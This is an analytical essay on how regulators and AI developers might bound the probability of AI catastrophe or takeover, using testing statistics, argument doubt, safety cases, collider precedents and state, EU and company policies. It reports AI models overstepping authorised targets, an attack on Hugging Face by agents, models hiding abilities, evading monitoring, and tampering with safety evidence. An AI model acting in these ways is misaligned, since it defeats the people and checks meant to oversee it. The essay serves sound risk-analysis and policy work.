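A defender of testing can reply that testers can count how often a model misbehaves, as with any other fault, without knowing its reasoning. Developers can then train the misbehaviour away or allow for it. Behaviour can also improve quickly. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a hard or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. At the launch of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and Astra 0% of the time. OpenAI also found no evidence that Astra concealed reasoning in ordinary text when testers told it to evade monitoring, and inferred that the danger may mostly be limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

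Measurement works well for common behaviour. If a model oversteps 48% of the time, the chance of not seeing it happen in ten independent trials is about one in 700. But showing that a behaviour occurs less than once in a million trials takes about three million trials without a case, by the rule of three.

Recognition of tests makes this harder. Suppose a model recognises a share a of its trials as tests and always behaves well in those. If it misbehaves in none of n trials, the upper bound on how often it misbehaves when it doesn't recognise a test is about

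3 / (n × (1 − a)).

If 10,000 trials are clean and the model recognised none of them as tests, the bound is 0.03%. If it recognised 90% of them, only 1,000 are informative, and the bound rises to 0.3%. If it recognised all of them, there is no bound. Testers can estimate the share it recognised from how often it mentions being tested, but Transformer points out that Astra puts less of its reasoning into words than earlier models did, so this estimate may be too low.

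Developers can also borrow the nuclear approach to sabotage by assuming that the model is hostile and testing whether their safeguards would contain it. They then don't need to estimate how often models turn hostile. But someone has to play the hostile model in the test, and people may not be able to imitate a system that is more capable than they are in the relevant ways. Developers could use the model itself, or a similar one, but the safeguards might then hold only because the model had not attacked them as well as it could.

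## How doubt about an argument limits the risk it can rule out

Suppose a developer gets past all these difficulties and reports to a regulator that the yearly chance of AI takeover is one in a billion, a tenth of the Yucca Mountain cutoff. Even if the regulator's experts can find no flaw in the reasoning, the chance that they missed one is surely far higher than one in a billion.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turned this worry into a formula. Let X mean that the catastrophe happens and A that the report's argument is sound. The report can give only P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound. The full probability includes the case where the argument is flawed:

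P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A).

P(not A) is the argument doubt, the probability that the argument behind the estimate is itself flawed. In their example, a report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. Its argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is also one in 1,000. The total is then

10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶,

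or about a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the possible flaw, so lowering the report's own estimate to one in a trillion would hardly change the total.

The same limit applies to inability arguments. They imply that P(X|A) is zero, but the second term, the probability that the argument is wrong and X happens, remains. At Tihange that term is tiny because the sea's location is not in doubt. When the argument is that an AI model lacks some dangerous skill, that term accounts for all of the risk.

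### How much doubt a cutoff allows

A regulator can also run the formula backwards. The second term alone has to be below the cutoff, so

P(not A) < cutoff / P(X|not A).

Suppose the cutoff is 10⁻⁷ per year, and the yearly chance of disaster is 1% if the argument is flawed. For the risk to fall below the cutoff, the chance that the argument is flawed must be below 10⁻⁵, which means that fewer than one in 100,000 arguments that look this good can be flawed.

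| Yearly chance of disaster if the argument fails | Doubt allowed at a cutoff of 10⁻⁶ | At 10⁻⁷ | At 10⁻⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10 million |
| 1% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| 0.07% | 1 in 700 | 1 in 7,000 | 1 in 70,000 |
| 0.001% | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |

The 0.07% row uses the average yearly risk in the expert panel's forecast for 2030, a reasonable starting point for a regulator with no safety argument to rely on. The bottom row is closer to the position of an engineer screening out falling satellites as a hazard to a reactor. Because debris has been falling for decades without wrecking a reactor, the risk would be small even if the engineer's calculation were wrong, so an ordinary calculation is good enough.

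### How often arguments fail

Ord and colleagues looked at retractions for evidence of how often scientific papers are wrong. Journals in a large medical database had retracted about six papers in every 100,000. A statistical model suggested that the retraction rate would be between one in 1,000 and one in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true rate of serious flaws is probably higher. A risk assessment for a dangerous project should get more checking than an average medical paper, but it would need far more to bring its chance of a serious flaw down to one in 100,000.

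They say an argument can fail in three ways. First, the background theory may be inadequate. Lord Kelvin, working before anyone knew that radioactivity heats the Earth, calculated that it was 20 to 40 million years old. Second, the theory may be fine but the model built from it too narrow. In 1954 American weapons designers expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield four to eight megatons. It yielded 15, because their model left out reactions involving one form of lithium, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

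The third possibility is a mistake in the calculation. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1–2% of the time, although they know that lives depend on them. Ord and colleagues think one error per 1,000 simple calculations is a reasonable guess for risk analysts. If T means that the theory is adequate, M that the model is and C that the calculation is correct, then

P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C).

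Putting each factor at 99.9% gives an argument doubt of 0.3%, which is 300 times too high for the 10⁻⁵ in the example.

Arguments about AI are weakest on theory and models, where there is little to check them against. The outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro provides an example. The case relied on the premise that human employees under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, but DeepMind did not define "severe harm". It labelled the support for this premise "threat modelling and examples", but *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* found only a short paragraph comparing AI systems with employees. One safety case can't establish an error rate, and this one may have been only a research exercise. But six people working one day a week for three months found serious gaps in it, so it would be extraordinary for the field to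 claim that only one of its arguments in 100,000 is flawed.

### Does doubt cut both ways?

If a report's estimate of a risk is one in a billion, doubt about its argument raises the overall estimate, because the risk could be much higher but hardly any lower. If the estimate is 30%, it is fair to object that a flawed report might have overstated the danger rather than understated it. Doubt also lowers estimates close to certainty. Suppose an argument that superintelligence would kill everyone makes extinction 99.9% likely if it is sound. If the argument has a 10% chance of being flawed, and extinction would be 20% likely in that case, the overall probability of extinction falls to about 92%.

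How far doubt should raise a low estimate is much less clear. It depends on P(X|not A), which Ord and colleagues admit is the hardest term to estimate, and many flaws would leave the risk low. If the satellite calculation were wrong by a factor of ten, the chance of a hit would still be only 2 × 10⁻⁸ per year. A sceptic about AI could say that most flaws in a safety case would also leave the risk low. That may be true, but the sceptic then needs a second argument that the system is safe.

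Another objection is that the method would forbid everything, since nobody can be certain that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that no known mechanism connects pencils with disaster, so not dropping the pencil is just as likely to cause one, and the two risks cancel out. This reply works for pencils but not for AI, because AI developers describe in their own safety policies how their systems might cause a catastrophe.

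The method raises the risk estimate even if it is probably wrong. If there is a 90% chance that it is wrong and the regulator should believe the report's figure of one in a billion, the overall estimate is still about one in ten million, which is a hundred times as high.

### How physicists argued away a catastrophe

Since the Trinity test, the best example of scientists using an argument to rule out a global catastrophe has come from particle colliders, which smash particles together at close to the speed of light. Critics feared that a collision might create a black hole, or a speck of "strange matter" that would convert the Earth into more of itself.

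The main reassurance that colliders were safe came from cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space. They have been hitting the Earth, the Moon and the stars for billions of years, often with more energy than any collider can produce, and the Moon has survived. This argument is powerful because it relies much less than a calculation would on understanding exactly what happens in a collision.

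But the cosmic ray argument has a gap, because whatever a cosmic ray creates keeps moving at enormous speed, while the products of a head-on collision in a machine may move slowly enough to do damage. For the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider near New York, physicists closed the gap in 1999 with a longer argument involving collisions in deep space, magnetic fields and the formation of stars. They put the risk from strange matter below 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year. Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in this argument. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of a mistake somewhere in the argument would be about 0.3%.

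The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a flaw in the argument. The anthropic shadow made the Earth's survival weaker evidence than it seemed. They corrected for this and got an upper limit on the risk of 10⁻¹² per year. The original argument was unsound, but its conclusion was apparently still true, so P(X|not A), the probability of a catastrophe if the argument is unsound, can be small.

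For the much larger collider at CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano wrote a safety analysis in 2008 with several lines of defence against black holes:

- Several physical theories predict that a tiny black hole would evaporate almost at once.
- If it did not, it would probably keep an electric charge. Charged black holes made by cosmic rays would then have got stuck inside the Earth long ago, and the Earth has survived.
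- If black holes neither evaporated nor kept a charge, they would either grow too slowly to matter during the Earth's natural lifetime or have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

The later arguments are meant to hold even if the earlier ones fail. The last relies on observations of stars, so a mistake about black hole evaporation would not affect it. Ord and colleagues praised the analysis but did not think it settled the question. If society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths from the collider, and the chance that the argument is flawed were one in 10,000, then the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%, and they saw no argument for a figure that low.

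### What courts made of it

The legal scholar Eric Johnson was more troubled by how the safety argument had changed. In *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), he recounts that physicists announced in 1999 that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. Two teams showed in 2001 that CERN's collider might. CERN's next report relied on the theory that such black holes would evaporate, which one of the theory's pioneers questioned in 2004. The 2008 analysis followed. This could be science correcting itself, or a search for any argument that would reach the desired conclusion. John Ellis, a CERN theorist who worked on a safety report, later called the reviews "a foregone conclusion".

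All five members of CERN's safety group worked in its theory division. Mangano said that if dangerous black holes were possible, the chance that a particular star would have survived was below 10⁻⁴⁰. Johnson answers that the chance of an error in the assessment might be one in ten or one in 100, so a judge can learn very little from such a number.

Opponents sued to stop the collider in *Sancho v. US Department of Energy*. A federal judge in Hawaii dismissed the case in 2008 for lack of jurisdiction, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2010. Neither court settled the physics. In an earlier case about the Cassini spacecraft, which carried 32.8 kg of plutonium, the judge did weigh numerical costs and probabilities, and refused to stop the launch.

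Johnson recommends that judges who can't evaluate the science look at the experts and their reasoning instead. They should ask whether the experts have careers at stake, how their organisation treats dissent, and how many judgement calls the argument requires. A short argument leaves less room for bias than a long one. These questions suit AI well, because the people who know most about a frontier model usually work for the company that wants to release it.

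### Why shared assumptions limit the gain

Independent arguments for the same conclusion can greatly reduce doubt. If two arguments each have a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and their flaws are unrelated, both fail only one time in a million. But suppose both depend on an assumption that has a one in 10,000 chance of being false. The chance that both fail is then at least one in 10,000, and adding a third argument with the same assumption can't bring the chance below that.

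*Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) gives an example from ordinary software. Engineers are 95% confident from testing that a program contains no unreachable code, and 90% confident from a separate analysis of the code itself. If the two doubts are independent, the combined doubt is only 0.5% (5% × 10%), which leaves 99.5% confidence. But if the engineers are only 90% sure that the two methods are independent and sufficient, their confidence falls to about 89.5% (99.5% × 90%).

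That penalty looks too harsh, because testing alone gave 95% confidence. Suppose instead that if the methods are not independent, the second adds nothing to the first. Confidence is then about 99%, but the 10% doubt about independence has still nearly doubled the remaining doubt, from 0.5% to 0.95%.

DeepMind's safety case had a similar weakness. Its two arguments for safety, that Gemini lacks stealth and that it lacks awareness of its situation, both relied on the disputed premise that severe harm requires both abilities. If that premise has a 10% chance of being wrong, no amount of testing for stealth and awareness can bring the doubt about the argument below 10%.

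### What AI has in place of cosmic rays

For AI, there is no natural record of systems more capable than the next frontier model operating harmlessly for billions of years. The closest substitute is the record of earlier models, which were weaker. Physics predicts that small black holes will evaporate, but developers have no comparable established theory predicting that a trained model will be harmless.

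A developer can argue that its model lacks a dangerous ability, that training has made the model unlikely to use such an ability, and that monitoring would catch the model if it tried. These arguments address different steps on the way to takeover, and together they are much stronger than any one alone. But as with the barriers against AI disaster, a model that hides its abilities and aims could make several of these arguments fail at once.

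The defences can also weaken over time. The DeepMind reviewers describe how a model already in use could damage a company's safety systems, deliberately or because staff rely on it too much, and leave a weakness that its successor could exploit. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, worked through the example of an imaginary robotics company that lets an AI agent write its product code. They concluded that an attack on the system for producing safety evidence can itself be a route to harm. Unlike a collider, which can't affect the telescopes physicists use to check whether it is safe, an AI model could interfere with the evidence about its own safety.

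Measures against misuse, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, don't depend on the AI developer's tests. Within biology, they are closer to the separate lines of evidence for the collider's safety than anything available for AI takeover.

### How much confidence can a safety case claim?

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried to quantify the doubt in a small part of an AI safety case about cyberattacks. The claim was that a developer could discover a new kind of AI-assisted attack and take its model offline within seven days: one day to detect the attack, five to revise the safety case and one to shut the model down. The claim had seven parts, counting the evidence for each step and the assumptions behind it, and all seven had to hold.

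If the parts are independent and equally reliable, 95% confidence in the whole requires a confidence p in each such that

p⁷ = 0.95, or p ≈ 99.3%.

Barrett and colleagues expect that to be extremely difficult for any of the parts, and a full safety case has many more. In their illustration, they used lower confidence values for the parts, between 60% and 90%, and confidence in the whole came to about 20%. A more cautious method, which adds up the doubts, gave zero. To reach the 99.999% confidence in the earlier example, the doubt about each of the seven parts could be little more than one in a million.

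The claim about detection is especially hard to support. Nobody can test whether monitoring will catch a kind of attack that nobody has thought of, so even a careful developer would have to guess how often monitoring fails.

Multiplying confidences penalises a thorough case for having more parts. Bloomfield and Rushby, who devised both methods, no longer recommend either for general use. Their newer approach gives more credit to arguments that support the same claim in different ways. But when they reworked the seven-day example, they still got about 22% for its three steps, because each step depends on the one before. They also recommend combining confidence in an argument with the risk that remains if it is wrong, using the same formula as Ord and colleagues.

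*How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024), which Barrett and colleagues cite, reports interviews with 19 people who work on safety cases. Thirteen had negative opinions of numerical methods, and only one had a positive opinion.

Regulators nevertheless accept aircraft whose critical systems should fail less than once in a billion hours. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) explain that engineers rely not only on testing but also on strong initial confidence in the software, based on how they designed and analysed it. If they are 95% sure it has no critical faults, then after n hours without a failure they can expect roughly another 10n failure-free hours, compared with n if they had only the test results. That is enough to start flying a few aircraft, and each month of safe flying supports the next. But the initial confidence requires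 "near-complete understanding" of how the system works, which nobody has for a frontier AI model.

Neither team names a level of confidence that a frontier developer could defend today. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that the absolute values from their original method "carry little significance", and recommend using them to compare arguments or find weak points. If a regulator needs a probability of failure, Bloomfield and Rushby would have the developer state it in the safety claim and justify it with evidence. Barrett and colleagues think developers and regulators could more realistically aim for a detailed shared understanding of the risks. They call 95% confidence only "modestly high" and doubt that it would be enough for a dangerous system.

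Even 95% confidence in a safety argument would be far too low to screen out the risk. If the yearly chance of disaster is 1% when the argument fails, a 5% chance that it fails adds 5 × 10⁻⁴ per year, which is 5,000 times a cutoff of 10⁻⁷. To meet that cutoff with 95% confidence, the yearly chance of disaster if the argument fails would have to be below two in a million, and a regulator who already believed it was that low would have little need for the safety case.

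## What laws and company policies require instead of a cutoff

No jurisdiction appears to have set a numeric cutoff or limit for the probability of AI catastrophe as of December 2026. California's law, among those that come closest, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. It covers incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage, but it attaches no frequency to that level of harm, as British nuclear regulators do for each level they define.

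### California's "foreseeable and material risk"

California enacted its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, in September 2025. The text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an online archive of AI laws. It defines a catastrophic risk as "a foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will materially contribute to harm on that scale in a single incident. In that incident, the model must do one of three things:

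- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

The list covers both mass-casualty misuse and loss of control, though a takeover that hurt nobody and destroyed nothing might fall outside the definition.

The act does not define "foreseeable" or "material", so one developer could argue that a one-in-a-million chance of takeover is immaterial, while another could argue that any chance of permanently losing control is material.

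A large developer must publish a framework describing how it sets thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk and how it manages the danger of a model getting around oversight inside the company, so it can't leave out loss of control. But the developer chooses the thresholds. If it set the takeover threshold so high that no model was likely to reach it for years, it would in practice exclude takeover without estimating its probability.

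The act requires rather little evidence. Before or when it releases a model, a large developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved, if at all. The developer may redact trade secrets and security information. About every three months, it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risk from using its models internally.

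Developers may not make "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A company that publicly called the risk of AI takeover negligible would need reasonable grounds. This check is useful, but it gives companies a reason to stay vague, because a claim that the risk is "low" is much easier to defend than an estimate of 10⁻⁸ per year.

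SB 53 also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days. These reports could eventually give the state something like the near-miss records that nuclear analysts use, but the definition of an incident is narrow. Three of the four kinds involve injury, death or catastrophic harm. The fourth is when a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test meant to provoke it doesn't count. Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, so that attack would count only if it was an incident of the fourth kind.

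### New York's version

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to change it. The law firm DWT's summary, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), explains that the changes, which she signed in March 2026, brought the act into line with California's law. Both states now define catastrophic risk the same way.

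An earlier version of the bill required harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, which FPF's *California's SB 53* describes as a narrower standard. Read literally, that wording would have excluded even a 10% chance of catastrophe.

New York is stricter than California in some respects. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, and fines can reach $3 million for repeated violations. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee the law and can write rules to implement it. The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) lets the office consider requiring additional reports, so it could perhaps ask developers to state their risk estimates in numbers. But it could not bar a company from operating on the grounds that those numbers were too high. Before developing or running a frontier model in the state, a large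 developer must file a statement of its names, addresses, main owners and contacts, and pay a share of the office's costs.

Both laws may be short-lived. President Trump has ordered federal agencies to challenge state laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard" for AI, and DWT considers both laws prime targets.

### Europe's acceptance criteria

The European Union comes closer to requiring a risk tolerance. Its AI Act imposes duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", and they can show that they comply by signing a Code of Practice. According to *AI Act Documents*, an online copy of the Code's commitments, signatories promise to specify "systemic risk acceptance criteria", determine whether their model's risks are acceptable, and decide on that basis whether to proceed with developing, selling or using it.

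Companies that sign the EU's code of practice can't exclude the two scenarios at the outset. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on how companies should apply the code, lists four risks they have to manage by default: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

In American nuclear regulation, the regulator sets the cutoff and the plant's owner works out which hazards fall below it. The Code reverses these roles. Regulators specify the main hazards, and each company writes its own test of how much risk is acceptable. A company could adopt Russell's one in 100 million per year, or it could use a capability threshold and no probability at all.

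The Code's wording on evidence is closer to nuclear practice. According to the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), signatories will often need methods that are at least state of the art "unless systemic risk can be conclusively ruled out" with less advanced ones. Simple arithmetic is enough to dismiss falling satellites, and a developer with a plainly harmless model could rely on an equally simple inability argument. But an estimate of 10⁻⁸ built from experts' guesses wouldn't rule out the risk "conclusively".

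### Who should decide how much risk is acceptable?

In November 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei outlined stricter legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Frontier labs would have to carry out risk assessments, accept outside testing and let evaluators work inside them. The government could block risky training. A lab would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one, though Amodei opposes a general pause.

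David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", the term for companies shaping regulation to serve their own interests, as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The worry is reasonable because a large lab can afford compliance staff that a start-up can't, and Anthropic would benefit if its existing practices became the legal minimum. But a power to block training could also be used against Anthropic, and legislators could protect smaller firms as California did, by placing most of the duties on developers with large revenues. Sacks's charge is a reason to keep Anthropic from writing the details, but it doesn't affect whether outside testing would make AI safer.

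A government that can block risky training has to decide how much risk is too much. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes choosing such criteria as part of planning, the first stage of standard risk management. Britain has not set such criteria. In its November report, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed the lack of definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds first among ten gaps in the country's AI safety framework. The committee thinks these decisions "must ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament", and be informed by scientists and other experts.

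That seems right, because the choice involves weighing lives against benefits, and AI companies have no special authority to make it for everyone. But Britain currently has little power to enforce an answer. Its AI Security Institute is not a regulator. It depends on companies' cooperation, so it may not see a model before release, and a company may not act when the two disagree about safety. The committee also points to the lack of any power to restrict or halt deployment, and it recommends a legal duty on developers to prevent harm.

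Prime Minister Andy Burnham took up several of these themes on 30 November, in an exchange published by Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee that wrote the report (Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). Burnham proposed four principles: human control at every level, transparency about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and making the most of AI's benefits while limiting its risks. He also read from a letter in which the AI Security Institute told him that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, though the Institute remained "highly uncertain".

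None of the principles includes a number. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) summarises the central principle as a rule that humans must always keep control of AI systems. Taken literally, the rule allows no risk of takeover, and no developer could prove that it complied. Officials would still have to decide how small the chance of losing control must be to satisfy the rule.

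### What companies promise

Until governments decide, companies set their own limits. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* graded the 2025 safety policies of twelve developers on 65 criteria. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A developer that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54%.

The graders came from SaferAI and used its own scheme of risk tolerances and required safeguards as the ideal. A low score therefore shows how far a policy is from that ideal, and a company may do more in private than it promises in public. The grades also predate Anthropic's new policy of February 2026. Still, the results on risk tolerance are striking:

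| What the graders looked for | Highest score |
|---|---|
| A risk tolerance, overall | 22% (Meta) |
| A tolerance described in words | 75% (Meta) |
| A tolerance combining severity and probability | 10% (Meta, OpenAI and Magic) |
| Measurable standards for safeguards against misuse | 10% or less |
| Reasons to think the safeguards keep risk within the tolerance | 50% (Google DeepMind) |
| A commitment to halt development if safeguards fall short | 50% (four companies) |

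A few company policies put numbers on the harm. xAI's policy covers attacks that cause more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. These definitions are clearer than "severe" alone, but neither shows whether the company would accept a 1% yearly chance of such harm or only one in a million. For misalignment, the risk closest to takeover, Google DeepMind declined to set any acceptance criteria because it considered its thresholds "exploratory".

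Nearly all the policies rely on capability thresholds instead, and most state them in vague terms such as "meaningful uplift". One of OpenAI's thresholds is more specific. A model reaches it by letting the company make a model generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keep that up for several months. xAI's draft policy also had specific thresholds, based on test scores. Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, exceeded the ones for hacking, and the final policy, released the following month, no longer contained them.

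Even a precise test score doesn't measure the probability of harm. Suppose two models each complete 60% of the tasks in a hacking test, but one is open to anyone and the other is available only to a few hundred vetted security engineers. The first is far more likely to help a criminal shut down a hospital. The probability of harm in a given year also depends on factors such as the number of attempts and how often safeguards fail, which can change while the score stays the same. Ten of the twelve companies scored 10% or less on tracking such changes outside the model.

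Some company policies exclude risks without using a probability cutoff. Cohere excludes risks from AI systems that act autonomously or copy themselves because, it says, studies of how likely such harm is are "limited in their methodological maturity". OpenAI and Meta decide whether to include a risk based partly on whether it is plausible, severe and measurable. Companies have to prioritize, and a risk that nobody can measure is hard to manage. But Cohere's reasoning would let a developer ignore a danger because scientists had not studied it well enough, which is the reason a nuclear regulator would keep such a hazard in the analysis.

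### How marginal risk adds up

Another common test is marginal risk, meaning the risk that a model adds to what already exists. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic might lower its own requirements if a competitor released a dangerous model without equivalent safeguards, because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". OpenAI had a similar clause. Meta committed to stop development only where a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. The template safety policy from METR (2025), which draws mainly on the EU's Code, also uses a comparison with a baseline, in a section on "similarly safe or safer models".

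The trouble is that the baseline moves. Let R₀ be the yearly risk today, and suppose every release may add up to a fraction g of whatever the risk is at the time. After n releases that use the full allowance, the yearly risk is

R₀ × (1 + g)ⁿ.

Start at one in a million, the cutoff for older American reactors, and allow each release to add 10%. The first adds only 10⁻⁷ per year, which would look negligible to almost any regulator. With twenty releases a year, the total then grows like this:

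| Time | Releases | Total yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 year | 20 | 7 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 2 years | 40 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 3 years | 60 | 3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 4 years | 80 | 2 × 10⁻³ |

After four years the risk is about 2,000 times what it was, and every company has passed the test every time.

The test can fail even if the baseline doesn't change. Suppose five companies offer models that give terrorists equally good advice. The yearly chance of a successful attack is 1% if at least one of these models is available and 0.1% if none is. If one company withdrew its model, the terrorists would use another and the chance would still be 1%. Each company can truthfully claim that its marginal risk is zero, though together they have made an attack ten times as likely.

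The companies' argument is reasonable for misuse. If a dangerous model is already freely available, a company that restricts its own loses customers and protects nobody. The argument is weaker for takeover, because a second AI system that might escape control adds risk regardless of what the first one does.

The American cutoff for new reactors is also relative, but its baseline is the risk of a single plant, so a safer plant gets a stricter cutoff. Under a marginal-risk test for AI, the baseline includes the risk from everyone's models, so each company is allowed to add more risk as the industry becomes more dangerous.

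Legislators can avoid this by fixing the baseline. SB 53 excludes the risk from information a model provides if people can already get it in a similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". So a developer may cite a textbook to show that the information was already available, but not a competitor's chatbot. The exclusion covers only information, and the act does not limit marginal risk in general. But the same idea would work in a company's policy. The company would compare its model with a world that had no frontier AI, and count the risk from the whole industry against one total.

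### The case for measuring capabilities

A good defence of policies that don't use probabilities is that capabilities can be measured now, while the probability of catastrophe can't. If a company reports that its model failed a set of virology problems, an outside laboratory can check the result within days by running the same problems, but nobody can check a claim that the risk of takeover is 10⁻⁸ per year. A capability threshold can also trigger extra safeguards before anyone is harmed, and using one requires assuming only that a more capable model needs stronger protection.

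Governments also have to act while they are still learning. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, calls this an "evidence dilemma": rules made too early may entrench policies that don't work, while waiting could leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 addresses this by letting companies design their own safety practices, requiring them to disclose evidence, and giving officials some means of checking it. Later laws can build on what officials learn, whereas a premature numeric limit might have produced only invented numbers. New York and Illinois have adopted similar approaches.

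Pairing a capability threshold with required safeguards has a precedent in nuclear regulation. American nuclear plants must be able to defeat a specified group of attackers, called the design basis threat. But a public body specifies those attackers, whereas AI companies mostly write both the threshold and the safeguards themselves, and can revise them when a model gets too close to the threshold. California lets a large developer make such changes if it publishes the new policy and a justification within 30 days.

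The defence also justifies more measurement than companies have promised. Companies can already measure how often a model's safeguards fail against skilled testers, and Gray Swan did so for 26 models in a contest in November. A company could promise not to release a model until that rate fell below, say, one in 1,000 attempts. That rate is not a probability of catastrophe, but outsiders could check it. None of the twelve policies in SaferAI's study contained such a limit.
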